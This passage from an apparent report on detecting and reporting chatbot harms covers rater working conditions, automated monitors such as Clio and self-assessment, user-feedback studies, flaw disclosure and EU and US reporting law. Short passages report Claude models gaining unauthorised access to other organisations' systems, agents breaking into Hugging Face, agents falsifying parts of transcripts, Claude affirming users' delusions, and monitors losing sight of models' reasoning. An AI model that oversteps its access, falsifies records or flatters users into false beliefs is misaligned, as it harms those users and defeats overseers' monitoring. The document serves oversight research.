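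Time pressure may also make the ratings worse. Another rater first had 30 minutes for each task, then only 15 to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words or more. In December 2024 Google told contractors that they could no longer skip prompts outside their expertise and should rate the parts they understood. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer, had to enter details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer, a subject she knew little about. When raters disagreed, they met to settle on an answer, and one worker said the more domineering person bullied the other into changing their rating.

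GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google said that its suppliers employ the raters and that their ratings don't directly affect its models. Ten workers can't represent thousands, and unhappy workers are perhaps more likely to talk to a journalist. But their complaints about deadlines resemble those of the raters for Bard, Gemini's predecessor. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* describes Bard's raters as working very fast for as little as $14 an hour.

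| Work | Period | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling toxic text in Kenya for OpenAI | 2021–22 | $1.32 to $2 after tax, according to Perrigo; $1.46 to $3.74, according to Sama |
| Attacking Anthropic's experimental chatbots | By 2022 | At least $15 on Mechanical Turk; $20 on Upwork |
| Rating Google's Bard | 2023 | As little as $14 |
| Rating Gemini for GlobalLogic | 2025 | From $16, or from $21 for "super raters" |
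| Testing models in German for Mercor | 2026 | $48 to $52 |

Pay in Kenya and the United States can't be compared directly because living costs differ too much, and advertised rates can overstate earnings. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that workers for Outlier, a platform for AI training jobs, said they received no pay for most of their training and meetings.

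### When a worker sees something alarming

Paid workers answer the questions that a company gives them, and those questions sometimes don't cover the most important thing the workers see. Microsoft's contractors, for example, compare disturbing images from its Copilot assistant and choose the one that best fulfils the user's prompt, according to The A.V. Club's *Microsoft contracts humans to review Copilot’s creepiest images*. A contractor who thinks Copilot should have refused the prompt needs another way to say so. OpenAI does give Project Lily's contractors a way to report problems, instructing them to escalate tasks "with potential safety concerns".

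Google described its raters' scores as "one of many aggregated data points". Averages are useful for measuring quality, but they can hide a single alarming answer. In 2024 Google's search summaries gave one user advice to put glue on pizza and another advice to eat rocks. A GlobalLogic rater told Bansal that he and his colleagues weren't really surprised, because they had seen "a lot of crazy stuff" from the models. He recalled that a push for quality began immediately after the public ridicule. This is one anonymous worker's memory, but it suggests that paid raters had noticed similar faults before they became a priority.

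Content that alarms workers may also no longer count as a violation under the rules. In April 2025 GlobalLogic told raters that a model could repeat hate speech or sexually explicit material if the user had supplied it. Google said its hate speech policy had not changed, though it had added an exception in December 2024 for cases where public benefits outweigh the harm.

Sama's workers had mixed results when they raised problems. One asked OpenAI's researchers how to label a sexual story in which consent was ambiguous, and the document that records the question contains no reply. A more serious case began in February 2022, when Sama started collecting sexual and violent images for a separate OpenAI project. Sama said that OpenAI then sent extra instructions mentioning illegal categories, and that Sama's East Africa team "raised concerns to our executives right away". Sama had already delivered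 1,400 images, some labelled as child sexual abuse. It ended the image work immediately, cancelled its other OpenAI contracts eight months early, and dismissed the employees who had failed to vet the request properly.

OpenAI called the request a miscommunication. It said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse and had not opened the ones in question. The concerns reached people who could stop the work, as they should. But four employees told Perrigo that their managers blamed the cancellation on bad publicity about Sama's work for Facebook. When the contracts ended, most of the text labellers moved to lower-paid work without their monthly bonus of about $70, and others lost their jobs.

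Some workers take their concerns outside the company. In May 2023 a contract worker at Appen, which also supplied raters to Google, wrote to the US Congress that the pace of work would make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". Others speak to journalists, often anonymously because their employers forbid it or because they fear reprisals. They have some reason to be careful. GlobalLogic's team of raters shrank to roughly 1,500 during 2025, and Slashdot published *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* days after Bansal's article. These job losses don't show that anyone was let go for reporting a harmful output, but people with so little job security may well keep quiet.

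## The case for automated monitoring

Supporters of automated monitoring don't want to depend on users and paid workers to notice harmful outputs and report them. People report only a small share of the harm they see, often late, and some users report far more than others. Software can read every conversation, including those that left the user satisfied.

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from conversations that users liked. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. In some conversations, Claude agreed with users that they were prophets or the targets of a surveillance plot, using words such as "CONFIRMED". About one conversation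 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 of this kind.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user had visibly come to believe something false. The share was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. The analysis applied each rating to the whole conversation, so users may have liked other parts of it. Even so, these ratings are a poor way to find harms that users don't recognise, and a company that used them to measure safety could be misled.

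### From a score to a human reviewer

A classifier scores each conversation on how likely it is to be harmful. Engineers can train one on examples that people have labelled, or they can give a language model a written definition of the harm and ask it to grade conversations. The company then chooses a threshold, and staff read only the conversations that score above it. A lower threshold catches more harm but also sends staff more false alarms.

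Even a good classifier can fill the review queue with false alarms, because most conversations are harmless. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful, and a classifier catches 78% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Staff would receive 780 harmful conversations and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 7% of what they read would be harmful. The classifier would still find far more harmful conversations than user reports would. If one harmful conversation in 250 led to a checkable report, as in the invented example of 10,000 harmful outputs, the company would have four.

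A second, more careful stage can shorten the queue. Sharma and colleagues first used a small model to discard conversations irrelevant to their question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The first stage kept almost 90% of the conversations that mattered. The larger model's grades fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that graded every mild case as moderate would pass it.

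The models also analysed each conversation separately, so they could miss harm that built up over several chats. They could rarely determine what a user did afterwards.

### Finding patterns that nobody searched for

To write a definition for a classifier, someone must already have thought of the harm. Test teams have the same problem. Anthropic built a tool called Clio partly to get round it. Clio groups conversations by what they have in common, without a list of harms to look for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

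1. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions have similar numbers, and sorts them into clusters.
3. A language model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and summary.
4. The software arranges thousands of small clusters under broader headings.
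5. An analyst browses the result as a map, which can show how large each cluster is or how fast it is growing, and picks out anything that looks odd.

An example run of Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

In ordinary research, Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, to protect users' privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's results, gives a minimum of 50 chats as an example. Anthropic drops this protection when it uses Clio for safety work. A small number of authorised staff can then trace a suspicious cluster to individual accounts and read the conversations.

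One such cluster contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a classifier that judged each one separately would have had nothing to flag. Together, the conversations revealed a spam operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts.

Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes in its classifiers. It compared their flags with scores from a language model and examined the clusters where the two disagreed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and conversations about the combat statistics of creatures in the game Dungeons & Dragons. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The comparison treated the language model's scores as correct, so it couldn't reveal mistakes that both systems made.

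Most of these examples involve misuse by users, but the method also works for harmful behaviour by the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues used Clio's clustering to describe how Claude encouraged delusions, and found that in most clusters the distortion grew during the conversation.

Clio is much less useful for rare harms. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it can miss a single extreme case, and that finding no pattern doesn't prove that none exists. A mistranslation that affects a few Persian speakers might never form a cluster, and the model that summarises the conversations might not detect the error. For now, a person has to look into a suspicious cluster before Anthropic acts on it.

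### Monitors in use in 2026

Anthropic has since added a check that Claude performs on its own conversations. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* that the system adds a short instruction after each answer, asking Claude to assess the exchange. Claude returns the type of any harm, a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. With Claude Fable 5, the check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Anthropic has used the check since June 2026 and says it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

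These are good results for a check that takes so little compute, but they measure agreement with another classifier, which may itself miss some cases. The check also looks for potentially harmful requests. Allan Brooks's requests were harmless, so a monitor of this kind could miss a case like his unless it also checked the answers.

A monitor can also fail because it is not run on the right conversations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company first used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, then scanned about 141,000 and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Staff found that set later while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models.

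Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million that had signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The transcripts came from tests and training rather than chats with the public, but the search shows that software can review a company's records on this scale.

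OpenAI had a monitor but was not running it when AI agents in one of its security tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this estimate itself, after it knew what to look for. The monitor reads the reasoning a model writes down as it works. According to Henry, METR found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

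Written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic and others increasingly worry that monitors will catch less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is therefore working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.

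This is a serious problem for detecting an agent that hides what it is doing. It matters less for flattery, stereotyping or dangerous advice, because the harmful text is in the answer.

### Whether users add anything

If software reads every conversation, a company might not need reports from users. Dai and colleagues disagree, arguing that reports provide different information from a collection of all chats because each report identifies something a person thought was wrong. But users also complain during conversations, and software can collect those complaints even if nobody files a report. There is disagreement about how useful these complaints are.

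Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of chatbot conversations. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and found that more than half contained feedback, most of it negative. In the same conversations, GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now well out of date, identified only 36% of the messages that contained feedback.

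Liu and colleagues then tested whether the complaints could improve a chatbot. GPT-4o-mini wrote two new answers to each question that had led to a complaint, one with the complaint and one without. For one collection, a reward model scored the answer informed by the complaint higher only 19% of the time when given just the original question, and 48% of the time when also given the complaint. They also trained two small models on the new answers. Including the complaints improved results in three of four comparisons on an easier set of test questions, but worsened them in all four on a harder set.

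The researchers found that users tended to praise a chatbot for not refusing an improper request, and that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In one example they published, a user got round a model's safeguards and then praised the harmful answer. A company that trained its chatbot to earn more praise of this kind would make it less safe.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that complaints are useful and that the graders are at fault. They started with 500 difficult questions, mainly about software, mathematics and logic, and a strong model's answers to them. Another model made four faulty versions of each answer, 2,000 in all, by swapping cause and effect, removing an essential detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing a logical condition. It also wrote the feedback a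 user might give.

A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) each tried to improve the answers, with and without the feedback. An LLM judge was given the changes requested in the feedback and checked whether each new answer made them. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,000 cases in which real users had complained about real answers.

They then showed the judge the two new answers together, without showing it the feedback, and asked which was better. The last column of the table covers only cases where the answer written with feedback had fixed the fault and the other had not, so a reliable judge should have chosen the corrected answer every time.

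| Cases | Model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the only fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted answers | Large | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Corrupted answers | Small | 43% to 49% | 78% to 81% | 81% |
| Natural cases | Large | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Natural cases | Small | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The small model's results are ranges because the paper gives two sets of figures for it. The judge could also declare a tie, so failing to choose the right answer did not always mean preferring the faulty one.

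The models improved even when they learned only that a corrupted answer was wrong, which is about as much as a company learns from a thumbs-down. The large model's success rate rose by about 3 percentage points and the small model's by about 10.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspected that models are poor at judging the errors they can't correct. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of answers from the small model. It chose correctly in 88% of cases where it had fixed the original fault without help, but in only 72% of those where it had needed feedback. This is a problem for automated monitoring, because a monitor that resembles the chatbot may miss the same errors. Claude's self-assessment could easily have this problem, although recognising a request for malware is a different task from spotting a reversed condition in code.

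The study doesn't show that users are better than software at finding harm. The corrupted answers contained errors of fact and logic, not flattery or abuse. Some of these could still do damage. In one example, the model removed the condition from a database command, so the command would delete every user's account instead of only the inactive ones. But nobody tested whether feedback helps with a chatbot that encourages a delusion.

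The results for natural cases are also less certain than they look in the table. When people checked a sample of the automatic scoring, agreement on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.81 for the corrupted answers but only 0.24 for the natural ones. The automatic judge may therefore have counted some natural answers as fixed when they were not, which makes the 34% and 54% hard to interpret. The 55% for corrupted answers is more reliable, but people did not check which of the two answers was better overall, because the annotators found that comparison too difficult.

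The researchers also left out two kinds of feedback that matter for harm. They removed all praise, so the study doesn't address Liu and colleagues' point about users who praise harmful answers. They also removed complaints that would not apply to everyone asking the same question, which a model judged to be just over half of the total. That was reasonable for a study of general errors, but it may have excluded complaints from users who found an answer demeaning.

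Liu and colleagues could be right about praise, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues about complaints. If so, a company should use complaints to find faults but should not treat praise, or the absence of complaints, as a sign of safety. Sharma and colleagues' finding about thumbs-up ratings is consistent with this.

### Software that explores and people who judge

Companies can use software and people together. In Park and colleagues' experiment with a shopping chatbot, AI agents did much of the exploring and people made the final judgements. The tester chose which prompts to send, read the replies and decided when to stop. The tester then confirmed or dismissed each failure the agents had flagged, and could edit the drafted report. Another agent grouped the finished reports for the company's staff.

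The agents' help more than tripled the testers' average success rate. Even on prompts they wrote themselves, testers succeeded 12.9% of the time with access to the agents and 4.4% without, so they may have learned from the agents' suggestions. But the testers decided what counted as a success, the agents' assessments may have influenced them, and nobody checked their verdicts independently. About half of the testers had no successes with or without help.

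There is less evidence that the testers exercised the judgement left to them. The agent that looked for failures flagged 275 of 310 turns, although the testers counted only 51 as successful attacks. Yet in the flagged turns, their choice of failure category matched the agent's 96% of the time, and their severity rating matched 81% of the time. They rated 43% of turns as high or critical in severity, compared with 14% when they worked alone. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without changing a word. One tester admitted to not having spent "much time actually thinking about it".

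The testers were students with 12 minutes for each half of the experiment, and professionals with more time might check more carefully. Park and colleagues' system keeps both verdicts when the tester and the agent disagree, so that staff can examine the difference. If testers gave their verdict before seeing the agent's, the record would also show how often they reach the same conclusion on their own.

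## The case for reporting to bodies outside the company

Nearly all user reports, tester findings and alerts from monitoring software go to the company that makes the system. Its staff can ignore them, keep them secret, or treat the problems they describe as narrower than they are. Supporters of outside reporting want the reports to go to a regulator, a research group or a public database as well, so that people outside the company can press it to act.

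The case for outside reporting doesn't depend on companies acting in bad faith, because a company collecting reports about its own system may accidentally narrow the scope of those reports, as Dai and colleagues point out. An outsider's questions can also turn up things that the company's staff missed, as happened when Anthropic gathered transcripts for METR.

Some faults also affect several companies at once. An attack that works on one chatbot often works on others, but *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that developers share reports with their competitors. Anyone who wants every affected company to know has to tell each one separately.

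### Collections built from the news

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, opened in November 2020. Members of the public can submit cases, which people review by hand. By October 2025 it held more than 1,200 incidents, 279 of them added that year, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to collect AI-related news from around the world rather than relying on submissions.

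Both collections depend on journalists, who have little reason to write about a small harm even if it happens to thousands of people. A chatbot may regularly give disabled users condescending advice without any single answer being newsworthy. Hoffmann notes that the AI Incident Database overrepresents cases that grab attention or fit a current public debate. It also misses harms that don't happen at any particular moment, such as the effect of an AI companion on someone's other relationships.

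The number of entries is a poor measure of harm, because one entry may describe a single event while another covers many that a journalist combined in one story. Some entries also concern a decision to use AI rather than a fault in it. When Dai and colleagues looked in 2025, the latest entry was about police in New Orleans using banned facial recognition software. The incident deserves a record, but an engineer couldn't learn from it how the software fails. The databases are more useful for finding out what kinds of harm exist than how common they are.

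### People who never used the system

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined 499 publicly reported incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection called AIAAIC. It left out the OECD's monitor, partly because software compiles it. Two researchers recorded who was harmed in each case, how they were harmed and what had gone wrong.

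They recorded problems with how people used the system 301 times, compared with 118 for development and testing, 112 for design and 9 for release. An incident could have more than one cause. Malicious use was the most common cause, recorded 198 times, and many of those cases involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings of real people. For example, fraudsters impersonated company executives, and people made pornographic images of others without their knowledge.

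Most of the incidents hurt someone other than the user. The victim of a deepfake has no conversation to rate and may not know which company's software produced it, so a feedback button doesn't help them. An outside body could take the complaint and work out where to send it.

Much of this is misuse, though, so the study provides less evidence about systems that cause harm without anyone intending it. When the person harmed was using the system, the most common cause was hallucination, in which the system presents false information as fact. Those users can usually report the problem by pressing a button.

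The proportions are also uncertain. Li and colleagues warn that the press may overreport deepfakes because they are sensational and easy to understand. When the researchers couldn't tell whether harm had occurred, they assumed that it had. In one case, a chatbot had convinced its user to have a dog put down, and they assumed the decision was wrong.

Velázquez and colleagues had earlier analysed 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI and found the opposite, that most harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues think generative AI causes different kinds of harm from older systems. That is plausible, but Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify their cases, so their method may explain some of the difference. A reporting system open only to users would still miss many victims, though nobody knows what share.

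### Flaw disclosure

A security researcher who finds a flaw in a program commonly tells its maker first and publishes the details later. Flaw disclosure extends this practice to AI by having people report reproducible flaws to the company responsible, under agreed rules and with legal protection. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) summarise a proposal they wrote with 32 co-authors.

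Under the proposal, a report identifies the system, gives the time, describes the fault and how to reproduce it, and names the policy that the fault violates. It also includes tags that help staff decide what to fix first. If the fault is in the system's answers, the reporter should measure how often bad answers appear for relevant prompts. Many failed entries in the OLMo bounty lacked this kind of evidence.

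A new Disclosure Coordination Center would receive the report and forward it to everyone who might need to act, including the developer, data suppliers, sites that host the model, makers of apps built on it and government agencies. The public would learn of the fault after a delay, which the center could extend if a company needed more time to fix it.

The legal protection is for researchers whose work might break a company's terms of service, which may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". A thorough test can involve both. Longpre and Appel ask companies to promise not to take legal action unless there is evidence the researcher broke the company's published testing rules. They also want companies to accept reports about safety as well as security, and to let people report anonymously.

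Existing channels fall short of this. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. Most asked for the model's name but had no standard field for its version or how the person had accessed it, although developers said they needed both. The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who file reports wanted a short form, while people who receive them wanted more detail.

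FLARE-AI, a tool for reporting AI faults, has a form with six required fields and an optional longer version with up to 30. Its first questions are whether the fault has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. Otherwise, the tool generates a report in a standard format and suggests companies, security agencies and databases that should receive it. The reporter decides which of them to send it to.

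In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) say their tool for reporting AI flaws came out in July 2026 as a demonstration that delivers reports to only a few organisations. They estimate that filling in separate forms to notify a dozen organisations could take a day or more, so the tool could save considerable time. They have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

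A central collection of reports would also attract attackers, because it would list unfixed faults. FLARE-AI avoids this risk by keeping no central copy, which leaves the recipients to look for patterns.

Flaw disclosure works best when a researcher has found a fault that others can reproduce. Allan Brooks could have described what happened to him, but he could not have said how often ChatGPT did the same to others.

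### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues proposed a method in June 2025 that doesn't require each person to prove a general fault. Aggregated individual reporting means collecting reports about one named system over time and acting on the patterns they form. It has three parts:

1. People affected by the system report their own experiences of it.
2. An administrator combines the reports as they arrive, to build up a detailed picture of how the system behaves.
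3. When the reports form certain patterns, the administrator acts on them.

Dai and colleagues give the example of a hospital whose doctors use AI to write up their appointments. Doctors and patients report mistakes in the notes. If mistakes keep appearing in notes about pregnancy complications, the hospital gives its maternity staff temporary rules for using the tool and informs the supplier. One wrong note might be chance, and the person who reports it doesn't have to show that it wasn't.

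The administrator in this example is the hospital, which is a customer, but it could also be the company that made the system or an outsider, such as a regulator or a campaign group. The company knows when it changed the system, can look up more data and can withdraw a bad version itself. It can also ignore the results or keep them private. An outsider knows little beyond what the reports contain and can't change the system, but can take the findings to the press or to court.

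Outside pressure has had mixed results. Fairfare, a project that collects data on ride-hailing drivers' pay, produced statistics that helped drivers organise and influenced legislation. YouTube responded publicly to Mozilla's RegretsReporter findings but never said whether it had changed its recommendations because of them. Money is another problem. Foundations pay for many outside audits, and some projects, such as the once-praised browser extension UberCheats, have disappeared.

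Public posts can reveal some shared problems without an administrator. Dai and colleagues compare the complaints about ChatGPT's sycophancy in April 2025 with Reddit threads from about the same time describing "spiritual delusions" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused. On Twitter, likes and reposts made it obvious that many users had met the same fault, and OpenAI withdrew the update. The Reddit threads read as separate personal stories, and OpenAI had taken no comparable public step when Dai and colleagues wrote. They suggest that the difference between the two sites may have contributed, but acknowledge the more obvious explanation that a faulty update is easier to undo.

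### Forwarding complaints or looking for patterns

The United States already has outside bodies that collect reports from the public on a large scale, though not about AI. Two of them use the reports in very different ways.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a regulator, keeps a database of complaints about banks and other financial firms. It passes each complaint to the firm, which must respond. The customer therefore gets an answer, which CCDH's researchers rarely got from OpenAI. But the bureau concentrates on individual complaints, and Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that came from the database as a whole, even though academics have found worrying trends in it.

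Two US health agencies run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System. Each report gives the brand and batch of the vaccine, the suspected side effect and some details about the patient. The agencies use statistical tests to look for side effects that people report unusually often, and a suspicious number of reports leads to further research or a public notice. They don't treat a single report as proof that the vaccine caused the side effect.

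Collecting reports in a database doesn't always reveal a problem quickly. Doctors drew attention to inflammation of the heart muscle after COVID-19 vaccination before anyone spotted it in the database of vaccine reports. Later analysis of the reports helped to establish that the extra risk was mainly to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that breaking the reports down by demographic group could have revealed this sooner.

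A similar system for chatbots would need to record which version each person used. A batch of vaccine stays the same after it leaves the factory, but a company can update a chatbot without its users noticing. A sudden rise in complaints might come from a new version that none of the reports mentioned. The company could attach the version to every report automatically, but an outside body would need the company's help or have to guess from the date.

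A regulator could take both approaches, forwarding each complaint about a chatbot to the company for a reply and searching all the complaints for patterns. A reply would have helped Brooks, and the search might have helped people who started similar conversations later.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some companies to report incidents and lets the public complain. An amending act that took effect on 27 July 2026 changed several of the Act's dates (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

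Article 73 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents promptly to national authorities, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. This duty was due to start in August 2026, but the amending act (Council of the EU text, 2026) postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Until then, the duty will apply to few systems. Most systems already on the market by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

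An ordinary chatbot isn't usually high-risk under the EU AI Act, but Article 55 places a separate duty on companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*) to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. This duty has applied since August 2025. It doesn't fully address the worry that companies hide awkward reports, because the company itself first decides whether something counts as a serious incident.

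Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets any person or organisation complain about a suspected breach of the Act. The AI Office handles complaints about most chatbots whose makers also built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and national authorities handle most others. The Office's online form requires the user's name, the place where the incident happened and a detailed description of the suspected breach, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. The complaint has to concern a breach of the Act, so a harmful answer isn't enough by itself, and few users will know what the Act forbids.

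According to the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, the authority must take a complaint into account in its work, but the article doesn't guarantee an investigation. By contrast, if a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a case, the Office must say within four months whether it will act.

If the Office takes up a complaint, it can order a company to give access to its system and keep relevant data, inspect the company's premises, and impose fines. It must publish its decisions on breaches and name the companies involved, but those decisions won't include how many complaints it received or set aside.

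Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. In November 2025, the AI Office opened a whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to an AI company, including employees, contractors and shareholders (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions. Legal protection against retaliation began on 2 August 2026, according to a Commission statement quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*. Contractors who rate chatbots' answers probably qualify, so they could report a suspected breach to the AI Office instead of to their managers or the press.

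Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store material that users provide, to let anyone notify them of illegal content. It is uncertain whether this covers a chatbot's answers, because the company's model writes them. The case is clearer for a shared conversation or a public post, because a user has chosen to publish it. The 2026 amending act does recognise that an AI system can itself qualify as a very large online platform or search engine.

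California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and lets the public report them too. The definition is narrow, covering events such as a loss of control over a model that causes injury or death. The office must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027.

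| Rule | Who reports | What must follow | Would it suit a complaint like Brooks's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Makers of high-risk systems | A report to the national authority or the AI Office | No, because users can't file one |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of the most advanced models | A report to the AI Office | Only if the company judged it a serious incident |
| AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone | The authority takes the complaint into account | Only if the chatbot's behaviour may have broken the Act |
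| AI Act, Article 87 | People with a professional link to the company | Protection against retaliation | No, but a worker who saw the conversation might report a breach |
| Digital Services Act, Article 16 | Anyone | The service decides on the notice and tells the sender | Probably not, because the content has to be illegal |
| California's frontier AI law | Developers must; the public may | Developers report within 15 days, or sooner in an emergency | No, because the definition is too narrow |

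None of these rules gives a user who has had a harmful conversation the right to complain to a regulator and get an answer from the company, a right that American bank customers have.

### Missing logs and false reports

Companies can object that outsiders are badly placed to check a report. Someone could edit a transcript or leave out the prompt that produced a shocking answer, and outsiders usually don't have the company's record of the conversation to compare it with.

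This is a good reason to involve the company, but outside review can still be useful. Adler had already left OpenAI when he reviewed Brooks's transcript. The AI Office can also demand a company's records, and it can make the company keep data, such as a conversation the company might otherwise delete before anyone asked for it. Incident databases and campaign groups have no such powers.

Open forms also attract false and careless reports. Dai and colleagues take this seriously and mention "review bombing", in which crowds flood a website with hostile reviews. Some complaints may be sincere but of little use, as many complaints about content moderation are. Dai and colleagues think only a working system would show how bad the problem is for AI.

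Requiring names, as the EU's complaint form does, should discourage some false reports, but it may also discourage people whose conversations were about suicide, sex or their health. The AI Office runs a separate channel for firms that build products on another company's model and want to complain about that company. PPC Land reports that the Commission keeps these firms' details for ten years after closing a case, and that the company they complain about can get access to the file. A small firm might well decide not to complain so that it stays on good terms with its supplier.

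Another option is to accept reports freely and check a sample before acting on a pattern. A body with the AI Office's powers could require the company to produce its records of the sampled conversations. A campaign group would have to ask the people who sent the reports for more evidence, and it couldn't trace some of them if the form had let them stay anonymous.

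## Whether people notice harm and find a way to report it

Users rarely press feedback buttons. One of the largest counts comes from Yuanbao, a Chinese AI assistant from the technology company Tencent. For *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 400,000 turns (single exchanges within a conversation) and described likes and dislikes as "extremely sparse". They found 65 dislikes in a random sample of 40,000 conversations (0.16%).

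People who use AI at work seem to rate its output a little more often. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of records from a coding assistant that Google provides to its own developers. The sample included only developers who had made more than ten requests. These 372 developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%), and in about 2% of their conversations. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) covers a public website where AI comments on research papers. Across 1,360 reviews, users voted for 1.5% of the comments and against 1.0%.

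These figures are votes as a share of all conversations, turns or comments, most of which contained nothing to report. So they don't measure the reporting rate, which is the share of people who experience a harm and then report it.

### From votes to a reporting rate

The Tencent and Google studies also looked for dissatisfaction that users expressed in other ways. In the 40,000 Yuanbao conversations, Hong and colleagues counted 10,337 repeated messages, 4,773 rephrased ones, 199 explicit complaints and 187 dismissals. In another 756 cases, the user moved on too soon to have read the answer properly. At Google, a language model detected negative sentiment in about 7% of turns, such as "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!"

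Comparing the votes with these other signs gives a very rough reporting rate. The table's last column applies each rate to the invented example, in which users noticed 4,000 of 10,000 harmful outputs and half of the reports had enough detail to check.

| What counts as dissatisfaction | Cases | Votes | Implied reporting rate | Checkable reports in the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao: every sign, including dislikes | 16,317 | 65 | 0.4% | 8 |
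| Google: turns with negative sentiment | About 2,500 | At most 200 | At most 8% | At most 160 |
| Yuanbao: only dislikes and complaints in words | 264 | 65 | About 25% | About 500 |

The lowest rate is probably too low, because people also repeat a question when they want another answer. The highest probably overstates reporting, because it leaves out people who were annoyed but neither complained nor voted. The 2% assumed in the invented example looks reasonable, but across this range, the same number of noticed faults could give a company anywhere from 8 checkable reports to several hundred.

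These rates also cover dissatisfaction in general. People may be more willing to report a dangerous answer than a long-winded one, or they may be too embarrassed to report it. None of the three studies measured whether harmful answers are reported at a different rate.

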